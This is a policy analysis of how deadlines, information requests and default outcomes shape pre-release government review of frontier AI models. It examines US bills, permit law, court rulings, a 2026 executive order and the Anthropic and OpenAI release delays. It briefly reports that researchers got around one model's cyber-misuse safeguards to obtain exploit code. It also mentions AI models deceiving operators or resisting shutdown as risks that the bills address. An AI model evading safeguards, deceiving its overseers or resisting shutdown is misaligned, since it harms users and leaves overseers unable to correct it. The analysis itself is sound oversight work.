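# Deadlines, information requests and deemed approval in the review of AI models before release

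## How a review clock works

A review clock is the set of procedural rules that determine when the government's deadline for a review starts, what interrupts it, and what happens if it passes without an answer. Unless a law intervenes, a company decides when to release its finished AI model to the public. A law that makes the company wait for a government review gives the government part of that decision, and how large a part depends on the review clock. Legislatures have long written such rules for building permits, mergers, chemicals and drugs, and members of Congress have begun to write them for AI.

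The models at issue are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for government approval of such models, uses almost the same definition. This definition is too loose for a statute, because a company must be able to tell whether the law covers its model. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, therefore sets a threshold for training computation. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who co-leads the bill, a frontier model is a foundation model (a broadly trained model that developers can adapt to many tasks) whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later substantial modification.

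In a pre-deployment review, a public body examines a model before the developer releases it. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) divides the making of a frontier system into the assembly of hardware, training and deployment, and notes that a government could require a license at any of these stages. A pre-deployment review takes place at the last stage. The developer may offer access to the model through a website, which it can later withdraw, or upload the model itself for anyone to download and alter. A refusal after an upload would have little effect. The American AI Security Act, a House bill of November 2026, illustrates what a reviewer might examine. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA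 Resources*. The agency would look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone build chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and it would look again before the developer deployed a substantially modified version.

### The five choices

The drafter of a review clock has to decide five things: the event that starts it, its length, what pauses it, what restarts it, and the default at expiry, which is the legal result if time runs out without a decision. State permit laws illustrate these well because the provisions are short and the stakes are usually a house or a business license.

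The clock may start when the applicant files, or only at acceptance, when the reviewer declares the filing complete. Minnesota's rule is close to starting at acceptance. The 2017 text of the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *15.992 Time Limitation* gives a state agency 60 days to act on a license application, but the 60 days begin only when the applicant has completed every required form correctly and supplied any additional information the agency requires. In Vermont, a zoning board's 45 days run from the end of its hearing, according to the law firm DRM. Both rules give the reviewer some control over when its deadline starts. The Hawaii State Legislature tried to limit that control by requiring agencies to specify what an application must contain and to check it for completeness in a timely manner, but "timely" does not specify a number of days.

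Legislatures tend to argue most openly about the length of a review clock. The Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan, wants 30 days for straightforward permits and 60 to 90 for the hardest, such as an air permit for a car assembly plant. Hawaii lets each agency set its own maximum by rule. The statutory limit is seldom the full length, however, because most clocks can be extended. In Pennsylvania, the applicant may waive or extend most planning deadlines in writing or on the record, according to the law firm Babst Calland. Applicants have reason to agree to more time, since a reviewer who is running out of it can usually reject the application. The Arizona Legislature's *6-1108. Failure to act on application as approval* allows the two sides to extend a 60-day period by agreement, and also allows the official who decides the application to extend it alone by giving notice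 of a hearing and then setting the date.

### Pause and restart

Reviewers often request more information during a review. Whether the request pauses the clock or restarts it can matter more than the clock's length, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a law gives the reviewer 60 days. A developer files on March 1 and the reviewer accepts the filing the same day. On April 20, day 50, the reviewer asks for further test results, and the developer delivers them 20 days later, on May 10. If the request has no effect on the clock, the deadline stays at April 30 and the reviewer must decide before the results arrive. If the request pauses the clock, the reviewer has the ten unused days left from May 10, and the deadline moves to May 20. If the request restarts the clock, the reviewer gets a full 60 days from May 10, and the deadline moves to July 9.

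In general, let *L* be the length of the clock, *r* the day of the request and *a* the number of days the developer takes to answer. Counting from the start:

- with a pause, the deadline falls on day *L* + *a*, here 60 + 20 = 80;
- with a restart, it falls on day *r* + *a* + *L*, here 50 + 20 + 60 = 130.

The difference is *r*, the number of days the reviewer had already used. A reviewer who can restart the clock therefore gains the most time by asking late, whereas under a pause the timing of the request does not affect the deadline. Repeated requests widen the gap. With two requests, each of which the developer answers in 20 days, a pausing clock runs out on June 9. A restarting clock runs until September 17 if the second request again comes on day 50, and with no cap on requests it might never run out. The developer's response time affects the deadline equally under both rules. It is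 the only one of the three quantities that the developer controls, although the reviewer may still judge the answer incomplete.

A statute can restart the clock without using the word "restart". In Arizona, an application does not count as filed until the official has received all the additional information he requires. On a literal reading, if he requests information on day 50, the 60 days have not yet begun. They run from the developer's answer, and in the invented example they again end on July 9.

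### What silence means

Legislatures have three main ways to treat a deadline that passes without a decision. Under deemed approval, the application counts as approved. In Arizona, this takes effect on the first day after the period ends. Under deemed refusal, the application counts as denied, which keeps the applicant waiting but gives it a decision to appeal. Pennsylvania's planning code has a similar rule. Babst Calland notes that where no deadline binds a zoning officer, the applicant can appeal to the zoning hearing board over the failure to act. Legislatures can also set a deadline with no stated consequence, so the applicant still needs the permit after the deadline passes. The Mackinac Center complains that Michigan's permit deadlines "lack teeth" in this way, and proposes deemed approval together with a refund of the fee.

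A missed deadline can also send the decision to a judge instead of settling it automatically. A bill in the Washington State Legislature would let an applicant who has waited more than 90 days for a variance decision ask a court to approve the variance.

Deemed approval can also require more than a missed deadline. California's Permit Streamlining Act, in FindLaw's text, treats an agency's failure to decide in time as approval of a development project. Thomas Mahon applied in February 1999 to build a house on each of two adjacent lots in San Mateo County and later asked a court to declare that the county's silence had approved them. In *Mahon v. County of San Mateo* (2006), Presiding Justice Jones affirmed the judgment against him because deemed approval depended on the "public notice required by law", and the county's notice did not qualify. The Act lets an applicant sue to force the notice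 or the hearing, but the agency can still benefit from its own omission. The notice requirement exists because neighbors who never heard of a project had no chance to object to it.

Some permits are exempt from such rules. Hawaii, for example, excludes those that the state issues under programs delegated by federal law. The Mackinac Center mentions an argument that would explain such an exemption, which is that the federal government might take back Michigan's power to issue permits if applicants began to receive them by default.

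### Waiting period or approval

The effect of an overworked reviewer doing nothing depends on whether the law sets a waiting period or requires approval. In a waiting period, the applicant may go ahead when the time is up unless the reviewer has stopped it. In an approval system, the applicant must wait for the reviewer to say yes. *Certified Safe* defines approval regulation as a scheme in which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval, which is based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety.

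Deemed approval makes an approval system work much like a waiting period, except that the applicant gets a formal permission it can show to customers and courts. A waiting period can also work like an approval system if the agency can keep extending it, because the company then effectively needs the agency's consent. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, set out principles for AI legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). They include, for example, a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop more advanced successors, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). This would limit use inside the company, not public release. An agency could extend the period substantially at its discretion, according to *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması*,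 a report in the Turkish business publication Ekonomist.

### Why have a deadline at all

Lawmakers who favor deadlines want predictability and a check on delay. An applicant that knows the last possible day for a decision can plan around it, and a reviewer that faces a deadline cannot kill a project by failing to act. DRM describes Vermont landowners who wait months for a zoning permit and ask their lawyers what can be done; the statutory remedy is deemed approval. For AI, part of the harm from delay is competitive. Smith, who favors licensing, warned that overbroad restrictions could needlessly halt progress and damage America's position. He also suggested that the most important attribute of an AI regulator might be speed in reacting to sudden breakthroughs, which a deadline does not provide. A deadline can force a reviewer to answer by a certain day, but it does not ensure that the reviewer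 has examined the model.

The main argument against deadlines is that a reviewer who runs out of time may rush the decision or let through something that nobody has examined. Researchers have tested the worry about rushed decisions on American drug approvals. Congress's 1938 drug law, passed after a medicine containing a compound used as antifreeze killed more than 100 people, gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to deny an unsafe drug. Congress raised the limit to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, as *Certified Safe* recounts.

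Sixty days may be plenty for reviewing a garage but too few for a frontier model, since nobody is sure what a sufficient examination of a model would be. In early 2024 Smith called the science of AI evaluation very much in its infancy and pointed out that developers were still discovering new capabilities in models they had already released. Testing has advanced since, but the doubt remains. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield, researchers at the AI Futures Project, responded to Amodei's proposals by arguing that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's potential dangers, so companies might "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", as Common Dreams quotes them. If they are right, a longer deadline would not help much, and their objection applies to every case-by-case review. It applies most strongly to deemed approval, which may be granted without any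 examination. Mistakes are also harder to undo than in medicine. In 1937 inspectors could collect the remaining 234 gallons of the poisonous drug, but no inspector can collect every copy of a model that the public has downloaded.

### The position in December 2026

No American statute appears to require clearance before a developer releases a frontier model. MeriTalk reports that President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up voluntary access for the government and disclaimed any mandatory licensing or preclearance. The accord he and the heads of the leading AI companies signed in September is also voluntary. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, December 4, 2026) describes several bills and discussion drafts in circulation and no clear consensus on what a final law would contain. California, New York and Illinois have gone further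 than Congress and enacted frontier laws, but *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes those laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

In practice, developers may be less free to release models than the law on paper suggests. The MONITOR Act, a new Senate bill, would require approval before release, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. Their reading is hard to reconcile with the text of the June order. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and want frontier legislation, but *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, cautions that divided government leaves the scope and timing of any law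 uncertain. *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and bills, lists as defunct an earlier Senate bill, from December 2024, that would have created a federal office to review AI models for national security risks and prohibited the deployment of risky ones.

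## The 90-day review in the 2024 Senate bill

The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have given the government 90 days to review a frontier model, but it did not state that the developer had to wait for the result. According to the bill's official text, Senator Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced it on December 19, 2024, with Jack Reed, Jerry Moran, Angus King and Maggie Hassan. FYI's *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act* (2024), a page in the American Institute of Physics' tracker of science legislation, lists no action after the introduction. The bill lapsed when the 118th Congress ended two weeks after it was introduced.

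### What the office could review

The bill would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Department of Commerce, led by a Senate-confirmed official. The office could review a model only if it met three conditions. Its training had to use more than 10²⁶ operations. It had to be either broadly capable and general-purpose, or designed to produce outputs about biology, chemistry, radioactive materials, nuclear development or cyber capabilities. It also had to be "accessible to users in the United States". Because the review would take place before release, a developer could argue that its model did not yet meet this last condition. A court would probably reject the argument, since it would leave the office with nothing to review, but a few more words in the definition would have prevented it.

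The office could prohibit a model only for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. In AGORA's copy of the text, section 5(c) also bars the office from requiring tests for any other risk. The office could not have stopped a model just because it tended to deceive its operators or resist being shut down.

Developers would have done the main testing themselves, using an evaluation that the office had a year from enactment to design. The office would then have graded the results against a standard rubric. The test was whether the model raised the risk above a baseline, meaning what a person could do to create such a threat without any frontier model. It is easier to check someone else's results in 90 days than to test a model from scratch, although the office might have wanted to repeat some of the tests. It would have had an authorized budget of $50 million, up to 50 staff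 hired outside the ordinary civil service rules, and employees on loan from other agencies.

### From the notice to the result

Under section 8(d), anyone who wants to deploy a covered model must run the evaluation, notify the office in writing and submit the findings. The office "may" then open a review under section 5(d), but it has no duty to open one and no deadline for deciding, and it must give the developer a result only if it opens one. A developer that hears nothing after filing therefore cannot tell whether the office has decided against a review or has not yet read the notice.

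The bill gave the office 90 days from accepting a notice to finish any review it opened. American foreign-investment reviews are also timed from acceptance. The bill did not define acceptance, list grounds for withholding it, or set a deadline for accepting or rejecting a notice, so an office that wanted more time could have left the notice unaccepted while it asked questions. The bill required the office to issue regulations within a year, and these might have supplied a checklist and a date for acceptance, but they did not have to.

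During the review, the office grades the findings, decides whether the developer has sufficiently reduced the five risks, and checks that it has complied with the rest of the Act. It also consults other agencies, such as the Department of Energy and the NSA, as it thinks appropriate. The bill sets four time limits for the review and what follows it:

| Step | Limit | Runs from | Stated consequence of missing it |
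|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 90 days | acceptance of the notice | none |
| Telling the developer the result | 5 days | completion of all action on the review | the office cannot use that review to prohibit the model |
| Second review, after a prohibition | 90 days | receipt of the developer's request | none |
| Appeal to the Secretary of Commerce | 90 days | not stated, presumably the request | none |

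The office may ask for any additional materials it considers necessary, and the developer must supply them. Nothing in the bill pauses or restarts the 90-day period when the office makes a request, so the answer to a late request may arrive after the review should have ended. A developer could try to use up the office's time by answering slowly, but it would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day, and the office could treat the missing answer as a reason to find the risks insufficiently reduced. A careful office would ask its questions before accepting the notice, when no deadline is running. Regulations probably could not have added a pause, since an agency cannot ordinarily extend a deadline set by Congress, but they could have caused much the same delay by requiring a lot of material before a notice counted as acceptable.

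The five-day limit is stricter, at least as written. Section 5(e) lets the office prohibit deployment if it finds that risks have not been sufficiently reduced and tells the developer so within five days of completing all action on the review. Because timely notice is a condition of the prohibition, an office that misses the deadline should lose the power to prohibit deployment based on that review. But the office largely controls when "all action" is complete, and the five days do not begin while it is still consulting another agency.

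If the office prohibits a model, the developer is entitled to an explanation and may request a second review, which the office must conduct and prioritize. The 90 days for this review run from receipt of the request, so the office has less control over when they start, although the developer must send whatever materials the office considers appropriate. The developer may also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. If every stage takes its full time, and the developer loses each one and files the next request the same day, the first result comes on day 95 after acceptance, the second on day 190 and the Secretary's decision on day 280. The bill does not limit how many further reviews a developer may request.

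### Whether the developer had to wait

The bill's only express ban on deployment is in section 9(a), which forbids anyone to deploy a model that the office has prohibited. No provision forbids deployment before acceptance, during the review, or after 90 days without a decision. On a literal reading, a developer that runs the evaluation and sends in the notice can release the model the same day and still comply with section 8(d). A developer that skipped the evaluation or the notice would face the daily fine. The prison term of up to ten years applies only to someone who knowingly deploys a model after a prohibition.

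A court would hesitate to infer a waiting period from a heading and a general purpose when the penalty for breaking it could be $1 million a day, but there is a reasonable argument for one despite the bill's literal wording. The drafters called the procedure a pre-deployment review and wrote its duties for a person "seeking to deploy", and a power to prohibit deployment is much less useful if the developer can always deploy first. If the model sits behind a website, the office could perhaps still order the developer to cut off access, because the bill's definition of deployment includes providing access, but the order would come too late once the public had downloaded the model.

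The drafters may have expected regulations to supply the missing rule. Section 8(e) allows the Secretary of Commerce to set timelines for the section's requirements, so the Secretary could, for example, have required notice 100 days before deployment. But if the office then took three weeks to accept the notice, the developer could release the model before the review was due to end. A rule against deploying until the office has finished would close that gap. Its legal basis is less certain, because the section's requirements are to evaluate and to notify, not to wait, but the office's general power to issue regulations for its reviews might have been enough to support it.

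The choice between those two rules would have determined the effect of the office's silence. A fixed notice period would have worked as a waiting period, and a ban until the office finished would have worked much like an approval system. The bill as written creates neither, so silence neither approves the model nor blocks it. After day 90 the developer has no clearance to show a cautious customer and no assurance that the office will not prohibit the model later. Congress might not have learned of missed deadlines, because the office's annual report had to cover the number and outcomes of its reviews but not how long they took.

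### Day 91 in court

American courts usually let an agency act after a deadline if Congress did not say what happens when the agency misses it. The leading case is *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986). A statute gave the Secretary of Labor 120 days to decide whether recipients of federal job-training money had misspent it. The Secretary missed the deadline for Pierce County, Washington, and later ordered the county to repay funds. The county argued that he had lost the power to do so, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Thurgood Marshall concluded that Congress had set the deadline to spur the Secretary into action, and that courts should not assume Congress wanted an agency to lose its power when less drastic remedies were available. In *Barnhart v. Peabody Coal* (2003), the Court observed that since *Brock* it had never treated a bare instruction to act by a certain time as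 ending the power to act later.

On that approach, the office could probably still have prohibited a model on day 91 or day 150. The text supports this reading, because the drafters made timely notice under the five-day limit a condition of the prohibition but attached no such condition to the 90 days. National security is also at least as important a public interest as the recovery of job-training grants. A developer that released its model on day 91 would have shared the risk of a later prohibition with its customers.

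The less drastic remedy is a lawsuit to force a decision. The Administrative Procedure Act, 5 U.S.C. 706(1), directs courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited such suits to specific actions that the law requires an agency to take. It added that when an agency has discretion over a decision, a court can order it to decide but cannot dictate the outcome. A developer could therefore have sued over a review that the office opened but did not finish, because under the bill the review "shall be completed" in 90 days. A suit over a notice the office never accepted, or a review it never opened, would have been much harder to win. Even a successful suit would only have produced a decision, which might have been a prohibition.

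Nor is success certain when the deadline has plainly passed. Many courts weigh delay by the six TRAC factors, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., set out in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984):

- the time an agency takes must follow a rule of reason;
- a timetable from Congress can give that rule its content;
- delay is less tolerable where human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation;
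- the court should consider how a faster decision would affect the agency's other priorities;
- it should also consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly;
- it need not find that the agency acted improperly.

For a developer still waiting on day 91, the best arguments would have been the 90-day timetable and the cost of holding back a finished product. The office could have replied that the delay was still only a day and that the public was safer while it went on examining the model. A long queue of other models would also have helped the office. In *In re Barr Laboratories* (1991), the federal appeals court in Washington accepted that the Food and Drug Administration had missed a 180-day statutory deadline for generic drugs, but refused to order a decision because moving one manufacturer to the front of the line would push the others back. An office reviewing only one frontier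 model could not have used that argument. The federal appeals court in Denver was stricter, holding in *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt* (1999) that when an agency misses a firm statutory deadline, the court must order it to act, whatever its competing priorities.

Courts can hear these suits even when the agency's decision concerns national security. An Iranian opposition group asked the State Department to remove it from the American list of foreign terrorist organizations, and the department missed a 180-day statutory deadline to decide. In *In re People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran* (2012), the federal appeals court in Washington gave the Secretary of State four months to decide and warned that it would otherwise remove the designation itself. The statute set no consequence for missing the deadline. The court added one, but only after a delay far longer than 180 days. A developer barred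 from releasing a model until the review was complete could have hoped for a similar order, but it would probably have come too late to matter for that model.

### A bill with no clock and a draft with 60 days

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Their bill has an express ban on deployment, which the 2024 bill lacked, but it sets no deadline for review. The developer of a system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must participate in a testing program at the Department of Energy and supply materials on request, which may include the system's code, training data and weights (the numerical parameters that training produces). The developer may not deploy the system unless it is complying with both duties. A violation costs at least $1 million a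 day, which was the maximum in the 2024 bill. The program would cover a much wider range of dangers than the 2024 bill, including loss of control, deception by AI systems and damage to civil liberties and labor markets.

The department could not block a model's release because of poor test results. It would have to give the developer a formal report, but the bill sets no deadline for it. The earliest release date would therefore depend largely on what "participate" means, which the bill does not define. If enrolling and answering requests is enough, the developer could release the model while the tests are still running. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill as forcing developers to submit their models for testing before they reach the market. If developers must also wait for the tests to finish, the release date would depend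 on how quickly the department tests.

Requests for materials could delay a release in the same way, because the bill doesn't limit their number or timing, and a developer with a request outstanding may be out of compliance. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a post on a specialist blog, pointed out that the bill gives the department no formal oversight power, but called the combination of the duty to provide information and the penalty "a de facto regulatory scheme". That seems right, especially since there is no deadline for a developer to enforce. A developer would have to persuade a court that the delay was unreasonable, or release the model and contest the fine. AGORA still listed the bill as proposed in a copy of the text collected in February 2026.

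The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, had proposed a full permit system in April 2024. Its *Release* (2024) introduced a model bill, a draft for members of Congress to adopt, which would create a new federal agency and emergency powers to deal with imminent AI threats. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's section-by-section commentary, *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived* (2024), developers of "high-concern" systems would need separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment, and would have to apply again after a substantial change to the model or its user base. A randomly selected panel of three officials would evaluate each application within 60 days, with help from private technical evaluators. Mowshowitz noticed that the draft openly allowed for the agency lacking the capacity to do this, and thought its drafters should be "a little less blasé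 about the possibility".

At 60 days for each permit, a developer that applied for the training, weights and deployment permits one after another could spend 180 days under review, and a panel could also ask for revisions. Mowshowitz saw no easy way to handle resubmissions under a system of random panels. Presumably, a second panel might want different changes from the first. The deadline would also give the developer little protection. If the panel missed it, the developer still could not go ahead without a permit, and its only recourse would probably be to sue over the delay.

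Critics disagreed about which mistake the draft's procedure should guard against. A rejected developer could go to an appeals board and then to court. Mowshowitz objected that this gave companies "multiple bites at the apple" when the worse error would be to let a dangerous model through. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the whole draft an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint", the legal term for a government bar on speech before publication. It is far from certain that courts would consider releasing a model protected speech, but if they did, the length of the review would become a constitutional question. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing law partly because it did not assure exhibitors of a prompt decision.

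The Center for AI Policy revised its proposal a year later. Its *Model Legislation* (2025) bases permits on independent private audits. If the developer has to obtain the audit before it applies, the government's deadlines don't cover the time the audit takes, so a backlog of audits could delay a release even if officials meet every deadline.

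## The 30-day access window of 2026 and two delayed releases

The bills in Congress did not advance, but the White House created a voluntary review period. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, invites developers to give the government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before they share it with selected partners. By the end of June, however, Anthropic had shut off two of its models to comply with a government directive, and OpenAI had postponed a public launch at the government's request. No legal deadline limited either delay.

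### From 90 days to 30

Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on May 21 but canceled a few hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks, his former chief AI adviser, raised concerns. According to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm that compared the two versions, the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials had pushed for 14. The signed order reduced the limit to 30 days. The only other notable change BGR found was that the agencies designing the program must also consult the Secretary of Commerce.

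Sean Cooksey, a managing director at the firm and a former counsel to Vice President Vance, called the result "a minor win for the tech industry" in an otherwise nearly unchanged document. He thought companies would still fear that a voluntary system would later become mandatory. Leicht likewise concluded in *Locked Down*, an August essay on government control of AI, that Sacks had won only a marginal delay and a shorter window. The 30-day figure gave officials a number to ask for, but it mattered less than it would have in a statute, because a developer could offer ten days or none.

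### What the 30 days cover

Section 3 of the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* sets out the review period. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary framework with developers. It also required them to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. A model above a certain threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Because the threshold depends on what a model can do rather than how much computation was used to train it, a developer may not know until late in development whether its model is covered.

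Under the framework, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". The word "other" suggests that the government counts as the first trusted partner. The developer and the government choose the rest together, so that these organizations can use the model to improve the security of critical infrastructure before everyone else gets it. Release to the public comes later, and the order sets no period for it. S&P Global (2026) leaves out this distinction and describes the window as up to 30 days before release. Hayes, Jolson and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that a public release typically follows the partner phase, so the open market can wait longer than 30 days.

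Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to its partners on September 1 and to the public on October 1. The government's access begins on August 2 at the earliest, 60 days before the public launch. Officials could then ask for another month with the partners without exceeding the 30 days, because the order does not limit the partner phase.

The order specifies only the length of the review period, which is one of the five choices that the drafter of a review clock has to make. The 30 days are counted backward from a date in the developer's plans, so there is no start event in the usual sense. If the developer postpones the partner release by two weeks, the text is unclear on whether the government's access should continue for those two weeks or stop at 30 days. The developer may also want to know first whether its model is covered. The NSA has no deadline for answering, and a three-week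 wait would add three weeks before the access period begins.

The order has no rule on information requests either. It refers to access to the model and does not mention test results or documents. Officials may ask for them, but the order neither requires the developer to answer nor specifies whether an unanswered request extends the review. The order also sets no default outcome for when the 30 days expire. This omission has little legal effect, because the developer never needed permission and may release the model on day 31 or on day one. Hayes and colleagues found no penalty for a developer that does not take part and no authority for the government to delay or block a release. They did expect commercial pressure, since the federal government is a large customer for many of these models.

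The 30-day limit gives a developer little protection. Section 5 of the order rules out any right enforceable against the government, so a developer could not go to court if officials were still testing on day 40. It could only end their access, release the model and accept any consequences.

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. It does not stop officials from using powers that Congress has given them elsewhere, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers. The Commerce Department used one of them ten days after Trump signed the order.

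### Anthropic's models under export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive work. The framework did not yet exist, but Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes weeks of pre-launch testing with the American government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organizations.

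Researchers at Amazon reported a way to get around Fable's safeguards. They had used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work and that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code. The government took the report more seriously. At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license. The ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

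The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, uses to tell a particular company that it needs a license for a particular export. Lutnick wrote that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Anthropic complained that he gave no specific details. The requirement had no end date. It applied "until further notice", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), and would last until BIS sent another letter revising or rescinding it, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos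 5* (2026).

Export law sets a review deadline only for license applications. Under 15 C.F.R. 750.4, BIS must resolve an application or refer it to the President within 90 days of registering it, not counting certain delays, such as those the applicant agrees to. If BIS had registered an application from Anthropic on June 12, the 90 days would have ended on September 10. Anthropic's published timeline mentions no application. The company negotiated to have the license requirement removed, and no deadline applied to that negotiation.

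A lawsuit over the delay would have been difficult too. In 50 U.S.C. 4821, Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, so a company could not bring the usual suit to compel an overdue decision. It could still have made a serious argument that BIS had exceeded its powers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the regulation Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, whereas his letter covered foreign nationals from everywhere. It is also doubtful that a company "releases" its technology, as the export rules require, when it lets a customer query a model, because the customer sees the answers but not the weights or the code. Commerce might have replied that a foreign competitor can train its own model on enough of those answers, a practice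 known as distillation. Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23, but BIS lifted the controls a week later.

Speed was one advantage of the letter for the government. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications. Members of Congress had already asked whether the Commerce Department had skipped an interagency and public notice process that the statute requires for controls on emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026).

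The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos without a license to organizations listed in an annex to a new letter. He left the restrictions on Fable in place. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) found it unclear what Anthropic had done to satisfy the government. Officials had told the company only that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. By the end of the month, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. BIS withdrew the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

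Lutnick's last letter also referred to promises about future models. According to Cyber Security News (2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, and to work with the government on release protocols for current and future models. The company separately promised officials "expanded early access" to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. This goes further than the executive order, whose 30 days relate only to the partner release, but the company did not specify a number of days.

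### OpenAI's limited preview

OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Lutnick partly cleared Mythos. Chief executive Sam Altman called it "bad news" that the model was launching in a limited preview and not with the open access OpenAI had planned. The company said the government had requested the limited preview. It had shown officials its plans and the model's capabilities beforehand and told them which partners would take part, according to statements quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Wingrove and Metz report that the government had also approved the partners.

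Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9, after a 13-day preview. OpenAI described a government request, not a license requirement or formal order, so the government had no legal deadline and the company had no legal duty to wait. The 30-day limit in the June order would not have applied even if the framework had been ready, because the delay fell between the partner release and the public release. OpenAI did not disclose how long officials had examined the model before June 26.

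The dates of the two cases give the following intervals:

| Delay | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, until the first partial clearance | June 12 | June 26 | 14 |
| Export controls on Fable 5 | June 12 | June 30 | 18 |
| Fable 5 unavailable to customers | June 12 | July 1 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 in limited preview | June 26 | July 9 | 13 |

Published figures for the length of the Anthropic suspension range from two weeks to three. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, gives 19 days, which is right for customers waiting for Fable. S&P Global's figure of roughly two and a half weeks matches the 18 days of controls. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, gives two weeks, as did Lutnick in a statement quoted by GovConWire, but that is accurate only up to the partial clearance of Mythos. *Fable’s Return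 and Fallout* rounds up to three weeks.

Both delays were shorter than 30 days, and far shorter than the 90 days in the May draft, but they don't show that American reviews are generally quick. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown met with Lutnick in person, and Semafor described the talks as intense and daily. A smaller company with a less famous model could hardly count on that much attention from a cabinet secretary, and without a deadline it would have no other way to speed up the review.

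Even short delays can harm a developer's customers. Hayes and colleagues mention that a new model may fix a known bug or security flaw in the old one, in which case a 30-day hold leaves companies exposed to the flaw for another month. The Fable suspension, by contrast, cut customers off without warning from a product they were already using.

### The unpublished framework

The government met the order's 60-day deadline for designing the framework. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on August 3 that the administration had completed the framework by August 1 but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it. The framework may contain the rules missing from the order, such as when the review starts and on what grounds it can be extended, but developers that have not read it cannot plan around them.

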